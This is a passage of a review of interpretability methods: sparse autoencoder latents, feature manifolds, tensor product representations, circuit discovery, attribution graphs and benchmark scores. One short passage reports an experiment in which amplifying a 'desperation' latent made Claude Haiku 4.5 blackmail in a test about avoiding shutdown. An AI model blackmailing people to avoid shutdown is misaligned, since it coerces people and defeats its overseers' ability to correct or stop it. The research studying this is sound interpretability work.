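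Peng and colleagues also promise less than exact atoms here. For a parent i and child j, and any number c ≥ 0,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + czⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − caᵢ)

so the child's direction can shift without changing which latents are active on which inputs. Their theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees only that the dictionary has latents active on nearly the right inputs. A negative c would be a step towards absorption. They exclude it by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent, in which case zᵢ + czⱼ would sometimes be negative.

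The word "nearly" narrows the gap further. Dorrell's condition on pairs excludes a child that never occurs without its parent. One dog on which the "animal" latent is inactive is normally enough to satisfy the condition, because z₂/μ₂ − 1 is then positive for at least one input where "animal" is inactive. A dictionary whose "animal" latent fails to activate on a few unusual dogs could therefore pass both tests. This makes "parents and children cannot coexist" much less absolute than it sounds, although the condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality.

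A practical disagreement remains about what happens as SAEs get larger. With a penalty on activation strength, the optimum approaches one latent per ray. With k matched to K, the SAE should learn the atoms, but nobody knows K for a real network. If k is too small, the SAE learns merged latents even without a penalty on strength, and Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK SAEs. If k is too large, agreement between seeds falls, as it did on Pythia. Peng and colleagues report some evidence for their side. When they raised k in the smaller SAEs to match the largest, the temporary loss of the "a" latent disappeared, which suggests that too low a k had caused the splitting. But their uniqueness theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with K active latents and more than M directions, so it gives no reason to expect that growth beyond the true number of atoms would be harmless.

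### Does the network use the atoms?

Even if SAEs of every size and seed converged on one list of features, that list would describe the activations, and the network's computation might use different variables. Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations, which capture the statistical structure of the vectors in one layer, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. Features of the model are the network's computational primitives, and a good sparse description of the activations might not contain them.

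In the coloured-shapes example, later layers might use colour and shape separately. Training an SAE would still favour merged latents such as "blue square", because they halve the number of active latents. The activations the SAE is trained on contain no evidence of this mistake. Adjusting the penalty probably wouldn't help, since the merged description is both sparser and shorter.

Activations can also contain structure that the network ignores. For example, a network might treat two inputs, x and y, as unrelated even though every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will show the curve, and an SAE can use hundreds of latents to represent segments of it, but none of those latents would correspond to anything the network does.

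A network's own calculations also leave by-products in its activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe an MLP that approximates x² as a weighted sum of ten ReLU neurons. The hidden activations have ten dimensions, but the output weights use only one direction, the one that gives x². An SAE trained on those activations would find directions that reflect the data, and probably none of them would be x². In this small network, the output weights show which direction matters. In a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups, the directions that matter would be very hard to identify, and the by-products might look perfectly interpretable.

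Smith also argues that some variables a network uses may have no meaning in terms of its input. A loop counter, for example, is essential to a program but matches no property of the text the program processes. A researcher who judges latents by the texts that activate them would discard such a variable as uninterpretable. Some knowledge may have no variable at all. A chess program can move its knights correctly because many small heuristics work together, even if no direction represents the rule.

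The uniqueness theorem does not rule out any of this, because its assumptions concern only the vectors f(x). Interventions are more relevant. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions that lacked some latents, removing stable latents harmed its predictions far more than removing unstable ones, so later layers do depend on what the stable latents carry. But removing "blue square" would also harm a network that reads blue and square separately, so this test cannot distinguish a primitive from a merged latent. Distinguishing them requires knowing which directions the next layer reads. That information is in the weights, and Chughtai and Bushnaq propose using it either to guide the decomposition of activations or to replace that decomposition.

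## Curved and combined structures as the unit

A direction can represent how strongly a property is present, but some properties involve more than strength, such as a day's place in the weekly cycle or a word's position in a sentence. Some researchers argue that these properties need a larger unit than a single direction.

### Days of the week on a circle

The days of the week can be represented as seven points on a circle, with day n at (cos 2πn/7, sin 2πn/7), so that Sunday is next to Monday. A single direction could also put the days in order, but the first and last would be furthest apart. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call such a circular representation a multi-dimensional feature. For them, a feature assigns a vector, rather than a single strength, to each input on which it is active.

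Any two ordinary features can be combined into a vector of two numbers, so the definition needs a test for whether the vector is one unit. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog are mutually exclusive, so neither would count as a single unit. The coordinates of a circle are dependent however we rotate the axes, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so in practice reducibility is a matter of degree. The circle still lies in a plane that a linear probe can read, so the dispute is only about whether every feature is one-dimensional.

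A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space whose points correspond to the values of some variable. To look for such manifolds, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE by the similarity of their directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Of the 1,000 groups, those that showed circles for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they did not find more interpretable examples.

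They then tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced one day's point on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answers only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a circle can exist without supporting this calculation.

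Even in a model that answers well, the circle may only supply the input to the calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model has a circle of months at the word "August", but rather than rotating along that circle, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant activations into ordinary addition prompts, the model never gave a month, and it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, if answers too high by exactly 100 are counted as correct. The addition does use circles, but with the periods used for decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12.

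It is also unclear whether the points between two days mean anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each day in a late layer of the same model. Moving the activations along the curve shifted probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving them in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. This looks like good evidence that the curve is the right unit.

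In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering in layer 2, before most of the network's computation. The output now changed in steps, moving little near each day and rapidly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that adding "very early" or "very late" moves a day's activation towards the neighbouring day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They concluded that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle.

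### Counting characters to the end of a line

Character counts are a better test of whether networks compute with curves than weekdays, which have only seven values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. If lines hold 50 characters, the current one has 42, and the next word needs ten, the model should predict a newline. Tokens do not explicitly include their lengths, so the network has to compute all these quantities. By the third line, Haiku was placing newlines correctly in prose that the researchers had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

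The average activation vectors for the 150 possible character counts trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. One direction therefore doesn't fully describe the representation, even though a linear probe after the first layers explains 98.5% of the variance in the count. A single line would need very long vectors to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too many dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

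Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its latents are each active over one part of the curve, and neighboring parts overlap. One latent is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Usually two latents are active at a time, and their relative strengths give a position between them, so the ten latents reconstruct all 150 points closely, with slight kinks in the reconstructed curve.

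To test whether the character count affects predictions, Gurnee and colleagues removed its subspace in an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on the line, subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average for another. This swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

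The network next has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents at the newline tokens. An attention head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. Suppose, for simplicity, that counts lie on a circle, with count i at angle ωi and line width k at angle ωk. If the head's weights rotate the current count forward by ωε, the score is

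cos ω(k − i − ε)

The attention score is highest when k − i = ε, so the head attends to the newline when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If counts lay on a single line through the origin, the score would be proportional to i × k, which does not peak at any particular value of k − i.

Haiku's heads perform this kind of rotation on the real, more complicated curve. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Together, several heads with different offsets produce a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values. Swapping average vectors on this curve also changed the line-breaking prediction.

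The final decision to break the line depends on the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the likely next word, w. Near the end of the network, the representations of r and w lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, with much less curvature, so the rule "break if w is greater than r" becomes a flat boundary between two regions. Gurnee and colleagues found this boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning a random position before a newline scored higher than a random other position 91% of the time.

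The account also predicted a way to make the model err. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in records of code changes, where they mark a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs that Gurnee and colleagues tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that diverted more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

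### What each description costs

Gurnee and colleagues consider the latents and the curve to be two valid descriptions of the same mechanism. The latents were essential for finding it. They had first tried probes and interventions alone, but they didn't know that the network represents line width separately from character count, or that it does so only at newlines. They found the right variables by using the latents and attribution graphs showing how the latents influence one another.

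Describing the computation with latents adds complexity, which the researchers call a complexity tax. The comparison with the line width becomes a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents, repeated for each head, whereas with curves it is a few rotations. But the geometric description took the researchers a lot of time and required a variable they could measure and order. For steps involving the meaning of words, they had only the latents.

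### How SAEs break up manifolds

Ten latents for one curve is a fairly tidy result. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, asked how often SAEs do this well. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds. Ordinary features are the special case in which every manifold is a ray. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. Otherwise, different latents cover different regions of it.

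| Regime | Latents active on the manifold | Typical coupling between them |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere | Positive |
| Shattering | Nearly separate sets in each region | Negative |
| Dilution | Many redundant, overlapping sets | Mixed |

In simulations with 48 known manifolds, the outcome depended on k, the number of latents allowed to be active. Capture was best near k = 4, while lower values led to shattering and higher values to dilution. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs of five designs all tended towards dilution. Years, for instance, activated some latents that respond to the decade and others that respond to the last digit. The reconstruction still preserved the geometry, but used many more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

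Many tilings can cover the same manifold, which could explain some of the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds. The line-breaking study provides partial counterevidence, since crosscoders of different sizes tiled the character counts in very similar ways. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tiling is anchored by the start of the line, a fixed point that a circle lacks.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover manifolds from the latents without labels. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and to −1 when it is not, and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

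p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct tendency of two latents to be active together or to exclude each other. Latents with strong couplings of either sign probably belong to the same manifold. The couplings separated the latents for colours, days and temperature well, but similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate them. The method also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround to group latents afterwards, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

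In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prefer to make the geometric object the unit from the start. They replaced each direction in the dictionary with a block of b directions and limited the number of active blocks. Only the total length of a block's contribution determines whether it is active, so rotating the axes inside a block makes no difference. The unit is the subspace, and the data can form any curve or surface within it. On simulated manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a latent in an ordinary SAE. Their results on real networks come from vision models, where most blocks used two to four dimensions.

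An independent test by Jerpelea and Ananthram, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), was less favourable. On simulated data, the block-sparse featurizer reached 77% recovery, against 36% for an SAE and up to 65% for an SAE with latents grouped afterwards. Some manifolds still split between two blocks, even with exactly as many blocks as true features. In real vision models, most features were spread over several blocks. Researchers must also choose the block size in advance, and Jerpelea and Ananthram could not get a mixture of sizes to train properly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a penalty that lets each block shrink to the dimension it needs.

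### Words bound to positions

Curves describe one variable at a time, but a sentence combines several elements. Adding up the directions for "dogs", "chase" and "cats" gives the same vector whichever animal does the chasing. A tensor product representation distinguishes the two cases by pairing each element, called a filler, with a position, called a role.

The phrases "house boat" and "boat house" can be represented using filler vectors (1, 2) for "house" and (3, 1) for "boat", and role vectors (1, 0) for the first position and (0, 1) for the second. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler f and a role r is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. Adding the products for both words gives a matrix for the phrase.

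| Phrase | Sum of word vectors | Tensor product representation |
|---|---|---|
| house boat | (4, 3) | Rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) |
| boat house | (4, 3) | Rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) |

Multiplying the first matrix by the role vector (1, 0) gives (1, 2), the vector for "house". This works exactly for any linearly independent roles if the vectors used for reading are suitably adjusted.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks use this format. After choosing a set of roles, they trained filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear map to imitate a network's activations, then replaced the network's own activations with the imitation. They did this in GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for every variable input token in every layer, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With roles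 suited to each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

They also edited individual pairs. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added those for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. In 98% of cases, the model then behaved as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. They could usually change a word's identity by editing only that word's vectors, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited other tokens' vectors.

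Each of these edits subtracts one pair and adds another, which changes the activations by the difference between two imitations. If the imitations are accurate, the result will be close to the activations for the new sentence, and the model should respond as it would to that sentence. The edits show that role and filler pairs contribute additively, but not how later layers use those pairs.

McCoy and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, which was whether the imitation generalizes to pairs left out of its training. The editing test can't establish that pairs share parts, because a network with a separate, unrelated direction for every pair, such as "scientist as subject", could be imitated by a sum of those directions and pass. If the directions were unrelated, the imitation could only guess which of n unfamiliar fillers belongs in which of n positions, with a 1/n! chance of being right.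 It clearly beat this baseline on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all but arithmetic, so the network seems to build most pairs from reusable parts.

### Would enough latents do the same job?

A defender of sparse latents can rightly reply that a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any of these structures approximately. Seven evenly spaced latents reproduce a circle exactly if two neighbours can be active at once. With n latents and only one active, the largest squared error is sin²(π/n), which is 19% for seven latents and 0.4% for fifty. Surfaces need more latents, since halving the spacing on a sphere takes about four times as many. If Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, seven latents may even describe them better than a continuous circle does.

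An accurate reconstruction can leave out the relations between latents. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that several latents can jointly represent a multi-dimensional variable, but an SAE does not group them as one feature. A researcher who ablates one of these latents removes only part of the variable, and may wrongly conclude that the variable hardly matters. Grouping latents by their interactions partly solves this problem. For character counts, a table of these interactions can also describe the rotation correctly, and differs from a direct description of the rotation mainly in being longer.

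The reply is weaker for roles and fillers. With 50,000 words and 100 positions, a dictionary needs five million latents to give every pair its own, while a tensor product representation needs 50,100 vectors and one linear map. The tensor product can also compute a prediction from the parts for a pair missing from its training data, which a dictionary cannot do, and in most of McCoy and colleagues' tests that prediction was good enough to preserve the output. Its disadvantage is that researchers must propose the roles, and the results depend on which they choose. For complex sentences, roles based on grammar approximated the activations at the final full stop much less well than roles based on word order.

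## Circuits as the unit

Latents, curves and role-filler pairs all describe what a network represents at some point in its computation. They don't explain how the network gets from one representation to the next, which some researchers think most needs explaining. For example, knowing that a model represents "Texas" is less useful than knowing that it worked out "Texas" from "Dallas" and then used it to reach "Austin".

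Barez and colleagues trace this approach to articles by Olah and colleagues from 2020, which described neural networks as features connected by weights into circuits. One of their examples was a car detector in InceptionV1. It has positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of the area it covers and from a wheel detector in the lower part. These weights show that the neuron detects windows above wheels. Features were still the smallest parts in this proposal, but explaining a feature required describing the circuit that computes it.

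Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read in this way. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a strong outgoing weight could be passing on either signal. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways, so "circuit" now has two meanings. A component circuit is a subgraph of the network's architecture, made up of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them. A feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are learned latents.

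### Circuits of attention heads

GPT-2 small completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2023 Wang and colleagues explained this behavior with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the text, where it steers heads called name movers away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

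To find such heads, researchers use activation patching with an altered prompt, for example one in which a new name replaces the second "John". They measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Patching a head's activations from the altered run into the original, called noising, shows whether the behaviour depends on that head's normal output. Patching in the opposite direction, called denoising, shows how much of the behaviour the head can restore by itself. The results can differ when either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, because noising one has no effect while denoising one restores the answer.

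Patching a head doesn't show which later parts use its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can test a single connection by changing the earlier head's term in the input of one later head and leaving it unchanged everywhere else. The ACDC algorithm automates the search. It starts with the whole graph and goes through the edges one at a time, replacing what each edge carries with the value from an altered prompt. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit, but they depend on the threshold and the order of testing, and each test requires running the model.

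Testing parts one at a time also gives misleading results when a network has backups, as GPT-2 does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 from noising the main name movers and 0.74 from noising the backup name movers, which take over when the main ones fail. The backups therefore looked far more important. When the researchers repeated the measurement with various later heads held at their normal values, so that those heads could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Their search method patches groups of heads together, starting with large groups and moving to smaller ones.

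A list of the right heads only shows where the computation happens, so Wang and colleagues also had to work out what each group of heads does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that finding circuits is increasingly automated, but explaining them still largely requires people.

### Circuits of sparse latents

Explaining a circuit should be easier if its nodes are readable. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used SAE latents as nodes. They trained or downloaded SAEs for the attention blocks, MLPs and residual stream of two language models, and wrote each activation vector as

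x = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here zᵢ is the strength of latent i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a learned offset and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. Because the sum includes ε, it equals the original activation exactly, so rewriting the network in this form doesn't change its output. Each latent and each error ε becomes a node.

To rank the nodes by indirect effect, they needed gradient estimates, because there are far too many latents to test one by one. The simplest estimate treats the output measure m as a straight line between a, the node's activation on the original prompt, and a′, its activation on an altered one:

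indirect effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

This fails where the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), with a = 0 and a′ = 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation, averages the slope at several points between a and a′. At ten equally spaced points from 3 down to 0.3, the slope is 1 at seven and 0 at the other three, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues used this method, kept the nodes that scored above a threshold, and scored the edges similarly.

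"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested circuits of SAE latents and error nodes on subject-verb agreement by setting everything outside the circuit to its average. In Pythia-70M, 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector that can carry a lot of information, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The paper also counted coordinates with no non-linearity as neurons, and Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of true MLP neurons are as small as circuits of SAE latents.

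Circuits small enough for people to read explain much less. Marks and colleagues studied an 86-node circuit in Pythia for sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has". Some latents detect whether the main noun is singular or plural, others detect the end of the relative clause and help carry this information to that position, and others promote the matching verb. This is a plausible algorithm, but the circuit retained only 21% of the model's performance.

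Marks and colleagues used the same approach to make a classifier less reliant on gender. The classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person read the latents in its circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender, without needing any data that lacked this correlation.

### Attribution graphs

SAE latents describe activations on either side of an MLP, but the MLP itself remains a tangle of neurons. A transcoder replaces the computation. It is a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, so its latents take over the work of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a cross-layer version. Each latent reads the input of one MLP and can write to the output of that MLP and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

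ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} z_k

where z_k lists the latent strengths in layer k and the columns of D_{k→ℓ} are the directions those latents write in layer ℓ. A property that would otherwise reappear as a separate latent in five successive layers can then be a single node.

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction produces a full replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the best such model for GPT-2 small had 589,824 latents and predicted the same next token as the original 59% of the time.

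Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's true output and its predicted output, as an error node with no inputs of its own. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation constants at the values they had on that prompt. The output now matches the original exactly, and everything between one latent and the next is linear. The strength of the edge from latent s to latent t is

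A(s→t) = Σ_ℓ z_s (v_tᵀ J_ℓ u_{s,ℓ})

Here, u_{s,ℓ} is the direction that s writes in layer ℓ, J_ℓ is the linear map from that layer to the input of t, and v_t is the direction that t reads. All the edges into t, including those from tokens and error nodes, add up to its input before the non-linearity, apart from a constant.

The resulting attribution graph is far too large to read. Researchers prune it by summing each node's influence on the predicted token over all paths, then dropping the nodes and edges with the least influence. They then usually group similar latents by hand. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes such graphs and lets users set latents to new values and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

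Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", another from the word "capital" to latents that promote naming a capital, and both lead to "Austin". In their city-to-capital test, Arora and colleagues repeated this study on neurons in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with a large influence and chose 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the general concept of a state was the only intervention that left the top answer unchanged.

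### What the benchmark scores mean

A convincing case study doesn't show how reliable a method is. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding component circuits in four language models. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, and simple and science-based multiple-choice questions. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

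where m is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. For m(C), activations from an altered prompt replace everything outside the circuit, and for m(∅), they replace everything.

The benchmark has two scores, both based on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and lower is better. Circuits that matched the network at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

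In the original comparison, the best methods were those that estimate effects from gradients and those that learn by gradient descent which parts to keep. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, then ran an open competition. These are some of the scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small:

| How the method scores or chooses edges | CPR | CMD |
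|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | Not reported |
| Straight-line gradient estimate | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Integer programming, after removing edges with unstable effects | 1.89 | 0.02 |

Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was a clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. A series of circuits with an average faithfulness of 1.85 must have an average distance from 1 of at least 0.85, so the same circuits cannot have a CMD of 0.03. The scores in a row of the table must therefore come from different circuits, one series chosen to perform well and the other to match the network.

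Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some parts of a network reduce the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. Suppose that m(∅) is zero, some heads together add 3 to the logit difference, and others together subtract 1, so the full network's total is 2. A circuit with only the helpful heads reaches 3, which gives it a faithfulness of 1.5. Its CPR is therefore higher because it leaves out part of what the network does.

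*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every edge a learned score. At each training step, the method draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring edges, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. This produces a single ranking that gives circuits of any size. In September 2026 the method ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. A CPR of 1 would match the network, so these circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the network does.

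Arora, Acharya and colleagues describe this flaw themselves, and add that CPR gives most of its weight to very large circuits, so even a random ranking gains about 0.25 as the circuit grows from half of the network to all of it. They propose another measure that counts how often a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. Their method also does well on this measure.

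Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method on the benchmark's public test data, using circuits made of whole components. Matryoshka Attribution scored higher on CPR, but most of its lead came from circuits that overshot the full network's performance. Their own method did better on CMD and on two further tests. The first measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers patch the circuit itself, and the second subtracts the damage to other tasks from that effect. At small circuit sizes, however, faithfulness rose slightly faster with Matryoshka Attribution. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the ranking of discovery methods can also reverse when researchers change how they ablate the rest of the network.

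The methods have improved, but the leaderboard mostly measures how well a circuit can perform the task rather than how well it describes the network. A circuit that described the network well would be small, and both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that circuits rarely meet all three conditions and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Connections as evidence about a latent

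A circuit might still help explain its own nodes. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes directly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found pairs of latents that look alike in both respects but have different effects.

Two latents both respond to green-related text when the model answers "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting the first changes the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second has no effect. Their connections explain the difference. The first leads to latents involved in naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second leads mainly to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours in web pages. The researchers therefore tested the second latent by asking for the hex value of green. Inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00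 to 0000FF, which is blue.

To test whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to be the effective one, then scaled the effective latent's rank from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

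| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average rank of the effective latent |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the latent | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions from the standard descriptions were barely better than chance. Downstream connections helped more than promoted tokens did, but predictions were far from good even with all the information. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

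They also looked at latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one candidate latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to latents about discussing it. Strengthening that latent made the model blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. If results like these hold up on larger samples, a list of labeled latents does not fully describe even the latents, because part of what a latent does depends on the downstream components that use its output.

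### Where the graphs go wrong

Flaws in a circuit's nodes carry over to the circuit. Suppose a model uses the same computation to spell "snake" and "short", but the latent for "short" has absorbed the information that the word starts with S. The two attribution graphs will then go through different latents, making one mechanism look like two. Using neurons as nodes avoids errors from a learned dictionary but makes the circuit harder to read. Even for verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

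Most attribution graphs also explain only one prompt. Goodfire's study shows why this is a problem, because it examined a behaviour researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to complete the second year so that it is later than 1711. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that, for many starting years, promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

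Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt and tested its most influential latents on about 100 starting years. The latents responded to large numbers in prices and measurements as well as dates. But one of the most influential promoted "62" even when the starting year was 1790, and another had an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Taken at face value, the graph shows a collection of narrow rules rather than a general comparison. Some of this narrowness may arise because the latents work together but were measured one at a time. Choosing them from a single prompt would also favour latents that specialise in years near 1711.

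Circuits averaged over many examples, like those of Marks and colleagues, are less tied to one prompt, but averaging can hide differences in how a network handles those examples. A better remedy is probably to test a graph's latents on new prompts, as Goodfire did, and to report where they stop working.

Attention is a more serious gap. Fixing the attention patterns makes an attribution graph linear, but the graph then can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) gives the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the answers and all the interesting reasoning goes into choosing which. In the line-breaking study, too, a central step took place in the attention scores, where a head compared two character counts.

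Attention heads may also be the wrong nodes. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders whose latents can each move information through a weighted mixture of heads. When they restricted each latent to one head, they needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same accuracy, and the latents were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, in which one attention behaviour is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours. If they are right, researchers who study component circuits face the same problem with heads that earlier researchers had with neurons.

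Attention patterns are not beyond the reach of feature circuits, though. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain them through pairs of features and add the results to attribution graphs. The algebra behind this is simple. Before normalisation into fractions, a head's score for a current token with vector h and an earlier token with vector g is hᵀWg, where W is a matrix of the head's weights. If h is a sum of latent directions dₐ with strengths zₐ, and g is a sum of directions e_b with strengths y_b, then

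hᵀWg = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ y_b (dₐᵀWe_b)

plus terms for the reconstruction errors. Each term is the contribution of one pair of latents, such as "this question needs an answer" at the current token and "this option is correct" at the earlier one. So the choice of where to attend can become part of the circuit. The graph also gets much larger, because 50 active latents at each token make 2,500 pairs for every score of every head.

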